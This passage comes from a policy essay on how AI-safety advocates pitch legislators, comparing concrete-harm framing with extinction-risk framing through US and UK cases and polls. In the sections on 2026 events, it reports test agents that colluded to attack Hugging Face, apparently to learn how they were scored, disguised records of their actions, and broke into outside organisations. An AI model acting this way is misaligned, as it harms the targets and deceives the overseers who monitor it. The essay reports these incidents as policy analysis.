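The post also warns advocates about making claims outside their own field. One group's website had claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The author thought any cybersecurity expert would see that the group didn't know what it was talking about. Criminals have little reason to shut down the internet, for example, and defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses. The group changed the page after he complained. Because present harms are easier to check than extinction, experts can more easily catch advocates exaggerating them.

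García Martínez warns about changing the message for each party, which legislators could discover by talking to each other. All these arguments assume that people will eventually notice when advocates hold back their concern about extinction. Opponents have searched hard for hidden motives since 2023, so there are some cases to check this assumption against.

### When opponents alleged a hidden agenda

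In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provides most of the foundation's money. Politico wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other worries and to the benefit of AI companies. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called the influence covert.

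Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later revived the accusation of secrecy against the Horizon Institute, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much AI safety work. The network also lost some influence in Congress. The forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a later Politico report that key lawmakers had toned down their worried language about AI. But Politico attributed this to new lobbying by companies such as IBM and Meta, which argued that strict rules would help China, so the accusation may have had little to do with it.

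Advocates promoted Utah's HB 286 as a child-safety measure. Republican Doug Fiefia introduced the bill in January 2026, and it would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ARI's *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill* put children in the headline but also mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections and cybersecurity provisions.

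*The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, called the child-safety argument "mere window dressing". It pointed out that the bill covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trained very large models, and that Encode had given Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) described similar lobbying by Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska and Tennessee. Encode told the newspaper it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. The Secure AI Project said it supported legislators who want to protect both children and the wider public against "severe harm" from advanced AI, a description that fits both halves of the Utah bill.

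HB 286 failed, but probably not because of these accusations. A House committee had supported it unanimously. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its one-sentence argument calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and doesn't mention donors or hidden motives. *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that an advocate for the bill told Axios the memo had doomed it. The Dossier and the Washington Examiner published their attacks after the session had ended. Narrower bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

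Humans First, a campaign group that began as a nonpartisan movement, faced the charge more directly. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the Center lent it money. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused it of posing as a grassroots movement and leaving its founders off its website. But at a public meeting in New York that March, an organiser told Spitfire News about the Center's role when the reporter asked, and speakers suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

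Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* says that such criticism seems to have been a major reason why Humans First became a purely conservative group in April. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Kremer said the reason was that left and right work too differently to share an organisation. Joe Allen, a co-founder who wanted to avoid both parties, left because of the change, and the criticism continued despite it. Both publications have interests in this dispute. Transformer's main funder is Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, and The Dossier's publisher advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group.

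The accusations did not shut Humans First out of conservative politics. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer was meeting members of Congress in July. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reported that the group was planning a bus tour against data centres in September.

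In these cases, the accusers objected mostly to undisclosed money and connections. The network Politico described was already warning of an AI apocalypse, so more candor about extinction would not have helped it, though openness about its donors might have. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, which supports AI safety, for obscuring its funding while its main opponent, Leading the Future, discloses all its donors. The industry has hidden its role too. Futurism's *Open Secrets* describes a Safe AI Coalition that asked activist groups to endorse child-safety policies. The groups said nobody had told them that OpenAI had founded and funded the coalition.

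None of these cases shows a legislator abandoning a bill on learning that its supporters privately feared extinction. This counts against Soares's prediction, although a legislator who lost trust in an advocate might just stop answering emails, which would leave no record. The evidence that stating the risk hurts advocates is slightly better, since the members of Congress who praised his book privately were not yet willing to endorse it in public. But an advocate sees that harm early and can tell how large it is. Any harm from holding back would come later, and it could make a legislator doubt everything the advocate has said before.

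### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI itself campaigned on a concrete harm before it concentrated on extinction risk. From December 2023 to June 2024, it called for a ban on deepfakes, which it defined as voices, images or videos generated by AI without a person's consent that a reasonable viewer would think were real. *Campaign against Deepfakes* claims the support of 64 UK legislators and a coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

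According to the campaign's policy page, sexual deepfakes increased by more than 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000 per cent. The page cited polls in which 86 per cent of people in the UK supported a ban. ControlAI wanted to let victims sue and to make it a crime to create or spread deepfakes. It also wanted to make companies in the supply chain liable, including AI model developers and suppliers of computing power.

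Two years later, Alfour wrote that ControlAI's success with the extinction argument showed that other AI policy groups were too timid. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the deepfake campaign had itself been misleading, because it exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics and offered little real argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted its staff thought deepfakes were so terrible and suspected they mainly wanted to slow AI down. He said that if AI posed no extinction risk, the costs of heavily regulating it because of deepfakes would clearly exceed the benefits.

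Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said the web page was for the general public and that Habryka should have looked for the detailed arguments in the full report. He asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI considered deepfakes to be, and which parts of the text made them seem worse than that. He also invited Habryka to write out his case against regulating deepfakes. These replies addressed the text more than the motive. Elsewhere in the discussion, Alfour said that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns to get funding started, and had later raised the money for a long one on superintelligence.

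Habryka has a point about the statistics. A 3,000 per cent increase means 31 times as much fraud as before, but the page gave no starting number, so the total could still be small. The page also said that no laws were effectively limiting deepfakes, but the campaign admitted in its own statement for parliamentarians that existing law "slows the sharing" of sexual images made without consent. The same two percentages appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*, which describes an allied campaign the Institute launched in February 2024.

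The charge of bad faith is harder to prove, because people can want deepfakes banned and also be glad if the ban slows AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which joined the coalition, had an obvious reason to care about fake voices and faces. Deepfakes were also a real problem, as the UK found when people used the chatbot Grok to make intimate pictures of others. But the proposal to make suppliers of computing power liable went well beyond the people who make the fakes. A legislator deciding whether that was reasonable might have wanted to know that ControlAI also feared superintelligence, which takes vast amounts of computing power to build.

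The campaign doesn't seem to have done ControlAI lasting harm in Parliament, since the group later collected 125 signatures for a statement that mentions extinction. Its two campaigns recruited politicians at similar rates, with about nine to eleven a month for deepfakes and nearly eight a month for extinction. The comparison is rough, because staff numbers may have differed and supporting a ban on deepfakes took less courage.

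### With every audience in the room

Lying, concealing and choosing what to say first are different, though people who argue about honesty in lobbying often conflate them. An advocate lies by asserting something they believe is false, and conceals by keeping a listener from learning a fact that matters to the decision, for example by dodging a direct question. Choosing what to say first does neither, because some point has to come first and the others can follow.

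One test is whether the advocate could say the same thing to a Republican senator, a Democratic aide, a bereaved mother, the group's largest donor and a newspaper reporter if they were all sitting at the same table. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* contains an early version of this test, warning that a plan is bad if it would stop working once the people it was meant to win over read about it in The New York Times.

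An advocate plainly fails the test by telling the senator that a bill has nothing to do with extinction after telling the donor that preventing extinction is its whole purpose. But the test doesn't catch a lie that the advocate tells everyone. A group could repeat a misleading statistic about deepfakes to the senator and the donor together without embarrassment, so somebody still has to check the facts.

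Concealment is harder to judge because nobody has to mention every belief they hold. An advocate for a chatbot law needn't list their views on tax. But a fear of extinction matters if it explains why the bill covers only the largest AI models, or if the advocate plans to return next year and ask for a ban. One test is to imagine a donor mentioning that fear to the legislator. An advocate who would hope the donor kept quiet fails, while one who would simply say, "Yes, that worries me most, but I also think this law is worth having on its own," passes.

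An advocate can open with a different sentence for each person and still easily pass the test, as long as they could repeat all those sentences to everyone. The table applies the test to several real pitches and two imaginary ones.

| Pitch | What happens to the fear of extinction | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media opens with companion chatbots | It isn't the group's reason for acting | Yes |
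| Kremer opens with children whom chatbots manipulated | She gives the children as her reason for joining | Yes, if she is also open about the Center's loan |
| Sherman takes "side roads" through jobs and data centres | He says publicly that it is his main concern | Yes |
| *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends opening with local harms | The essay says the danger is no smaller for that | Yes |
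| ControlAI campaigns against deepfakes | The group also campaigned openly on extinction | Probably, but its motive is disputed |
| An advocate opens with bioterrorism and changes the subject when someone asks about superintelligence | The advocate conceals it | No |
| An advocate opens with deepfakes and denies fearing extinction | The advocate lies about it | No |

Soares would set a higher standard. He objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says only that "we can all agree" AI-made bioweapons would be bad. That person would pass the test above, because they could say this to the whole table and answer any question truthfully. Soares's test is whether they have named the central problem and said how bad they think it is. An advocate who has done this can still tell a senator who disagrees that they are happy to work together wherever their interests overlap.

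Alfour goes further and says that anyone who works in AI policy and believes in the extinction risk is being dishonest if they don't make that abundantly clear. "Dishonest" seems too strong for someone who would answer truthfully if asked. But advocates who believe in the risk do have an obligation to raise it, because a legislator who has never heard of it won't know to ask. A doctor who treats a broken finger and doesn't mention a tumour hasn't lied, but the patient would have good reason to be angry. The obligation depends on what the advocate believes, so it applies to Sherman, who meets it by speaking publicly, but not to a children's charity that doesn't fear extinction.

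## Can attention won with concrete harms become action on extinction risk?

An advocate who starts with the harms of chatbots may win only a law about chatbots, even if they say openly that they fear extinction. To reduce the risk of extinction, the legislators who backed that law would then have to support limits on how companies build the most powerful AI systems.

### A law written for a different danger

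Soares objected that rules against deepfakes would not stop superintelligence, and the same objection applies to most laws passed in response to a visible harm. Such laws usually regulate what a product does to the people who use it. A company could fully enforce age checks on its chatbot while training a far more capable system that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law on chatbots offered to the public would not have covered that model.

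Data centres present a similar problem. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that US communities voted on roughly 45 local data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 that restricted data centres. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A developer could satisfy them by paying for its own power and installing quieter cooling, then train whatever it liked there. Fewer data centres might slow AI development a little, but companies can build in another county.

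The mismatch is smaller for some measures than for others. Independent audits, compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection could help with both chatbots that encourage suicide and agents that escape from a test, as long as the law also covers systems before their release. Age checks could help only with the chatbots. An advocate who opens with harms to children can therefore reduce the mismatch by asking for audits, although a legislator may reasonably wonder why a law to protect teenagers covers models that no teenager can use.

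A second worry is that legislators who have passed one AI law will think they have dealt with AI. Passing a law takes up committee time, and ministers can point to it when someone asks for another. Baroness Lloyd did something like this when she answered a question about superintelligence partly by pointing to existing rules. But California's governor signed laws on catastrophic risk and children's chatbots within weeks of each other, so one law doesn't necessarily block another, at least when separate groups of advocates are pressing for each. Nobody seems to have tested whether a law on present harms makes legislators less interested in extinction risk.

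### The stepping-stone reply

Supporters of the harm-first approach can answer that a first law does not have to solve the whole problem. Legislators respond to a visible harm by creating legal duties and a regulator to enforce them. The regulator hires staff, demands information from companies and finds gaps in its powers. Legislators can then fill those gaps by amending the existing law, which is usually easier than starting again. Americans for Responsible Innovation has something like this in mind when it calls for "regulatory muscle".

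Each step can fail. The regulator may lack money, or its staff may know about social media but nothing about training AI models. Legislators may also widen the law in ways unrelated to extinction. The UK's Online Safety Act is a good test case because it followed a child's death and has since grown.

### What happened to the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017, after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father, Ian, spoke publicly about what she had seen. In 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year. The Act requires online services to assess and reduce certain risks to their users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The government had published proposals on internet safety the month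 before Molly died, so her death was not the law's only origin. But her family's story made it much harder to treat the subject as a matter of children's self-discipline, and turned attention to how companies designed their services.

The bill began to widen before it became law. In 2021 a joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft. IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to online safety bill* lists what the committee wanted to add, including fraudulent advertising, unsolicited sexual images and flashing images sent to trigger epileptic seizures. The committee also wanted to require pornographic sites to keep children out. Versions of all these are in the final Act. A lawyer quoted by Computer Weekly said the committee had moved beyond harmful content towards a much broader scope that included the algorithms that deliver it, though she wondered whether Ofcom had the resources.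 So a law that many people associate with a teenager's death now also protects adults from scams, which is the kind of growth we would expect if the stepping-stone argument is right.

Extending the Act to AI proved harder. After the 2024 Southport attack, false rumours spread online and riots followed. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then began an inquiry into misinformation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the committee found the Act "already out of date" because it failed to deal adequately with generative AI. Quinn reported that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, had also acknowledged that the Act "may not" cover some forms of AI.

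The committee wanted companies that offer generative AI to give Ofcom risk assessments and explain their safeguards, according to Computer Weekly. In *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*, the children's charity 5Rights Foundation welcomed the committee's call for rules on both the development and use of these products, having made the same call itself. This is encouraging for the stepping-stone argument because a children's group and a parliamentary committee had moved from social media content to how companies develop AI. But Digital Watch reports in *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections* that the government rejected almost all of the committee's recommendations, even though it accepted almost all of its conclusions.

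Ministers acted on chatbots in 2026, and peers approved their new power to amend the Act that March. The existing law helped, because ministers could amend it and Ofcom was already enforcing it. But Molly Russell's death and the committee's warnings had not been enough to make ministers act, and they did so only after a new scandal, with new victims, over fake nude pictures made with Grok.

The comparison therefore supports only part of the argument. Parliament created a regulator after a visible harm, and committees, campaigners and ministers added further harms and services. But the Act still deals with what people encounter online. It gives Ofcom no general power over how a company trains a model or tests it in private. An AI agent can break into another company's servers without any user seeing harmful content. To regulate that, Ofcom would need new powers, different experts and access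 to systems that companies keep secret.

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a new AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator rather than a wider Online Safety Act, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The rules would apply during development, and the regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and stop companies from deploying a system. The Online Safety Act may have accustomed MPs to putting legal duties on technology companies, as a defender of the stepping-stone argument could say, but the committee could also have copied the regulation of medicines or aircraft.

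Legislating may also take too long. Nearly six years passed between Molly Russell's death and the Act, and the main duties to protect children took effect almost two years after that. An advocate who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could accept a similar schedule for AI. But Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, thinks AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, a law that Parliament widens later would come too late.

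### A calculation with invented figures

The argument about strategy depends on how many legislators each pitch wins over and what share of those go on to support limits on superintelligence. Suppose advocates approach 100 legislators' offices. A harm-first pitch persuades 60 of them to support a law on a visible harm, and 1 in 10 of those later backs limits on superintelligence, for a total of 6 offices. An explicit pitch about extinction wins over only 25 offices, but 4 in 10 of those go on to back limits, for a total of 10.

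With these invented figures, the explicit pitch ends with more offices backing limits, although it wins fewer than half as many offices at first. The harm-first pitch does better only if its carry-over, the share of its initial supporters who go on to back limits, is higher than 1 in 6, or 10 of its 60 offices.

The answer is sensitive to the figures. If only 2 in 10 of the offices won by the explicit pitch went on to back limits, that pitch would produce 5 and the harm-first pitch would be ahead with 6. More generally, because the harm-first pitch wins 60 offices to the explicit pitch's 25, it stays ahead as long as its carry-over rate is more than about 42 per cent of the explicit pitch's rate.

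| Quantity | Invented value | Nearest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Offices won by the explicit pitch | 25 of 100 | 48.5 per cent of UK politicians signed ControlAI's statement, counting only those who agreed to a meeting |
| Their carry-over to limits on superintelligence | 4 in 10 | no direct measurement |
| Offices won by the harm-first pitch | 60 of 100 | 64 UK legislators backed ControlAI's deepfake campaign, which is a count and not a rate |
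| Their carry-over to limits on superintelligence | 1 in 10 | no measurement |

The September 2026 letter supporting Sobel's ban gives a loose upper limit on the share of politicians who accepted the explicit pitch and then backed action. If all of the letter's 70 or so signatories were among the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, roughly three-quarters of those 93 would have signed both. The true share could be much lower, since some people may have signed the letter without ever signing the statement.

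The calculation depends most on how often legislators won over by concrete harms go on to support action on extinction risk, which nobody seems to have measured. A researcher could start by counting how many of the 64 legislators who supported ControlAI's deepfake campaign later backed a ban on superintelligence. Eleven or more would put the rate above 1 in 6. This would still be a generous estimate of how often legislators make that move unprompted, because ControlAI may have explicitly briefed some of the 64 on extinction risk in between.

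The calculation also leaves out some important factors. Sixty offices might be enough to pass a law that saves children's lives, which has value even if none of them ever thinks about superintelligence. Advocates can also return to an office, so the explicit pitch does more harm than the figures suggest if an office that rejects it would never agree to another meeting. Offices also differ in influence, and one committee chair may be worth more than ten other members.

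### Events that fit both framings

Several events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave advocates examples of harm that had already happened and that involved losing control of AI. Legislators can connect escaped AI agents to superintelligence much more easily than they can connect a chatbot's harm to a child, so attention to these events might be more likely to become action on extinction risk.

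The most important was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises an assessment by METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do. More than 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and the 700 or so that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them. Some also disguised records of their actions. METR mostly examined one week of activity and did not determine when OpenAI first knew. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, though Mondaq (2026) attributes their internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

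On 8 September, Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Nobody could observe the catastrophe he predicted, but he was a named insider who had given up his job. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

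### How American legislators described the attack

Four letters that members of Congress sent to Sam Altman describe the same attack quite differently.

| Date in 2026 | Who wrote | How they treated the attack | Extinction or existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat | a failure to contain and detect a cyberattack | not mentioned |
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | a possible threat to national security | not mentioned, but they ask about self-improving AI |
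| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator | a failure of safeguards and honest disclosure | not mentioned |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | "reckless" conduct by OpenAI | mentioned as part of his investigation |

Ogles and Ramirez lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, so their focus on that subject is unsurprising. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked for a briefing on how OpenAI secures its tests. They also worried that safety guardrails can stop defenders from using AI to investigate an attack.

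Representative Casar and his colleagues wrote that "These are no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" in a letter with 23 numbered questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Most are about who knew what and when, but two concern loss of control: whether OpenAI will keep pursuing AI that could repeatedly improve itself before it has better safeguards, and whether any model tried to weaken the company's control over future models. Readers who knew the extinction argument would recognise it in these two questions, while others would see a thorough security inquiry. OpenAI referred Casar to its published reports and a conference presentation, and his office sent another letter.

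Less than a month after the August letter, Casar and Sanders announced their ban, which Ansari also sponsored. Casar and Ansari had both signed the letter, so at least two of its 29 signatories went on to back limits on superintelligence. This is the closest thing in Congress to an observed case of attention to concrete harms leading to action on extinction risk, but Casar's questions suggest that he was already thinking about the larger danger when he wrote the letter.

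The day after Coxon resigned, Blumenthal wrote to Altman about agents that had posted nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website, and complained that OpenAI's newest model is harder to monitor (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He used this to argue for compulsory independent audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The letter did not mention extinction, although he had raised superhuman AI with Altman at the Senate hearing in 2023. The audits would still be relevant to extinction risk, so a legislator can treat the attack as a reason for controls on advanced AI without raising extinction.

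Hawley explicitly linked the Hugging Face breach to extinction risk. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley said his investigation would cover the hacking and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". He cited Coxon and Hubinger, who had both spoken publicly about extinction that week. He then returned to more immediate dangers, asking what would happen if agents broke into banks and utilities and who would be legally responsible.

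The contrast between the letters suggests that the attack alone did not lead most of these legislators to talk about extinction. Hawley did so after people from inside the companies had made that connection. Sanders and Casar are a partial exception, because they announced their ban before Coxon resigned. With so few letters, the order is weak evidence, but it fits the focus group findings from August, when participants heard about the attack as part of an argument about catastrophic risk. Advocates who want legislators to see escaped agents as a warning about superintelligence probably have to explain the connection.

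Senator Hawley seems to have taken up child safety and superintelligence together, so his record does not show that one led to the other. In September 2025 he demanded documents from technology companies about chatbots that endanger children, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He introduced his bill covering superintelligence the same month. A year later he was investigating existential risk, which could look like carry-over from child safety if the earlier bill were overlooked.

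### One event, several remedies

Not everyone saw the attack as a reason for tighter rules. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, argues that Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help. The letter warns that companies and governments may turn to foreign AI if they think American systems are unreliable or that Washington might suddenly cut off access. This is a reasonable point about cyber defence, but it weighs against restricting advanced models.

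Public Citizen, a US consumer group, drew the opposite lesson in its 31 July open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The letter called the attack a "historic inflection point" and asked Congress to investigate and to consider stronger laws on how companies develop and test advanced AI. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

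Coxon's resignation produced more talk about extinction. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz calling AI a "catastrophic risk" and recalling that Elon Musk had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI. Ted Lieu called the resignation "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act. Lori Trahan mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence.

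The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto one bill. The wider response was less united. Cruz and Sanders were working on separate legislation, and Lieu and Sanders each used the resignation to support a proposal they already had. Dramatic events seem to have helped existing proposals more than they changed anyone's choice of remedy. An advocate without a draft on superintelligence ready in September might have seen the attention go to audits and off switches instead.

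### Cyberattacks and loss of control in Britain

British politicians also used the summer's events in both ways. Mondaq connects Sobel's bill to the escaped agents, and when Sobel introduced the bill he said that AI systems would never again be so weak or have so little autonomy. Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter about "the unsafe development of super intelligence". According to Mondaq, he argued that governments should step in whether or not the insiders' warnings were genuine. This argument is useful to politicians who cannot judge the warnings, because governments would have reason to act whether the danger is real or the companies are misleading the public about it.

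The Jakarta Post argues that the British debate is moving AI safety from technology policy into national security, where governments are more willing to impose costly restrictions. This could help advocates of a ban, since ministers already spend heavily to guard against dangers that may never arise. But national security also gives governments a reason to build powerful AI before their rivals do, and Trump tends to speak about China in those terms.

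Burnham raised both subjects on 30 November. He told MPs that the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Nobody had established who was responsible. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In these attacks, people use AI as a tool, whereas his "tipping point" warning was about AI that nobody can control.

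Burnham's remedies for the two dangers differed too. On cyberattacks, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would introduce tougher fines and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On AI that improves itself, Burnham offered international talks and asked companies to cooperate with testing. Part of the difference is unrelated to framing, because the bill was already in Parliament and no British law could stop an American company from building superintelligence in the United States. A further £500 million in the Budget covers both dangers, because it pays for cyber defences and for testing advanced AI.

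Still, the bill clearly illustrates the mismatch. It brings data centres under stricter security rules, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous system inside a well-defended one. It may not even cover the harm that made it seem urgent. After the attack on the department, the government had to promise an amendment requiring a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

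## Which framing is more likely to divide legislators by party?

Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so even the Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027 will almost certainly need some Republican votes to pass a law on AI. A pitch that wins over every Democrat but makes Republicans suspicious would be a poor way to get those votes. Partisan suspicion could also block a law in Britain if an incoming government saw AI safety as its opponents' cause.

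### How an issue acquires a party

Many legislators, like most voters, have no settled view on how to regulate AI. To work out where their own side stands, they look at what party leaders say, who sponsors the bill and which donors have taken sides. They also look at which older dispute the issue resembles, because they already know the arguments from that dispute. A Republican who has spent years opposing environmental permits may assume that the same arguments apply to a "licence for advanced AI".

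Such signs can outweigh the content of a policy. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described either a generous or a strict welfare programme to students. When he didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When he added that one party's legislators supported the programme, students followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered, and denied that the party's position had influenced them.

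Legislators know more about policy than students do, but they also have more to lose. A Republican who backs something the president has ridiculed may face a challenger in the next primary.

### The climate comparison

Some campaigners look to the climate movement as a model. Transformer notes that it grew from scientists sharing concerns among themselves into a global issue. Its history in Congress is less encouraging. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) reports that in Gallup polls from the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

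In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) suggest that Republican voters became more sceptical of climate science because they saw Democrats champion climate and came to see it as a Democratic issue. A common alternative explanation is that fossil fuel companies and sceptical think tanks turned Republicans against the science. Merkley and Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages about climate were common, and that Republican voters became more sceptical as these messages increased. This timing doesn't rule out other causes, but it suggests that a prominent Democrat could make AI safety partisan before any Republican leader attacks it.

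An occasional show of unity may not prevent a party divide. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. When he ran for president a few years later, he called appearing in it one of the dumbest things he had done.

The size of the danger doesn't seem to explain why Americans divided by party over climate change. British politicians heard similar warnings, and only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. If AI follows the same pattern, party division may depend less on whether advocates warn of extinction than on which politicians repeat the warning.

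### Extinction risk in Britain and America

ControlAI's supporters come from all the main UK parties, as do the signatories of the letter backing Alex Sobel's ban. The main division is between ministers and everyone else. Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the ban and Labour ministers rejected it, so an MP who wants to follow the party has no clear line to follow. That could change quickly if a party leader campaigned for or against a ban in an election.

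Americans also started out with little partisan divide over AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an April 2025 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and Republicans and Democrats were similarly apprehensive about its effects. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey published in July 2026, about 85 per cent of each party's supporters saw at least some risk to society from AI.

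By autumn, surveys that asked about extinction found a difference between left and right. Politico polled 2,064 adults in mid-September and grouped them by their 2024 vote. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right called the risk significant. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of AI. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

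President Trump may have widened the gap. He posted his attacks on extinction warnings on 14 September, during Politico's poll and almost four weeks before ABC's. But the two polls asked different questions, so the timing is only suggestive.

Neither party has won much public trust on AI yet. In the ABC poll, 26 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent trusted Republicans more and 49 per cent trusted neither. In April the two parties had been roughly level. Democrats and Republicans also largely agree when a question is about control rather than extinction. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing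 too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

### "Doomers" and the hoax

"Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, has described the warnings as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season. This lets a Republican dismiss an advocate's argument without considering it, on the grounds that the advocate has rich backers and some of them worked for Biden.

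In a post that Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reproduces, Trump wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood, "are the same people" who had warned about climate change. He also accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. The comparison gives voters who already think climate change is a hoax a reason to dismiss warnings about AI too.

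Trump mentioned data centres and the end of the world in the same sentence, so an advocate who begins with a local data centre may still be given the label.

Not all conservatives have followed Trump. PJ Media's commentator, who writes for a conservative audience, said that calling the warnings a manufactured hoax was "not helpful". Steve Bannon headlined an event in Washington with Bernie Sanders the day after Trump's posts, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, but only 49 per cent of other Republicans did. Trump himself allowed for some caution, telling a conference that "we have to be a little bit careful", as CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports. A Republican who wants an off switch can quote that line, but it will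 be much less useful to one who wants to ban superintelligence.

### Sanders as lead sponsor

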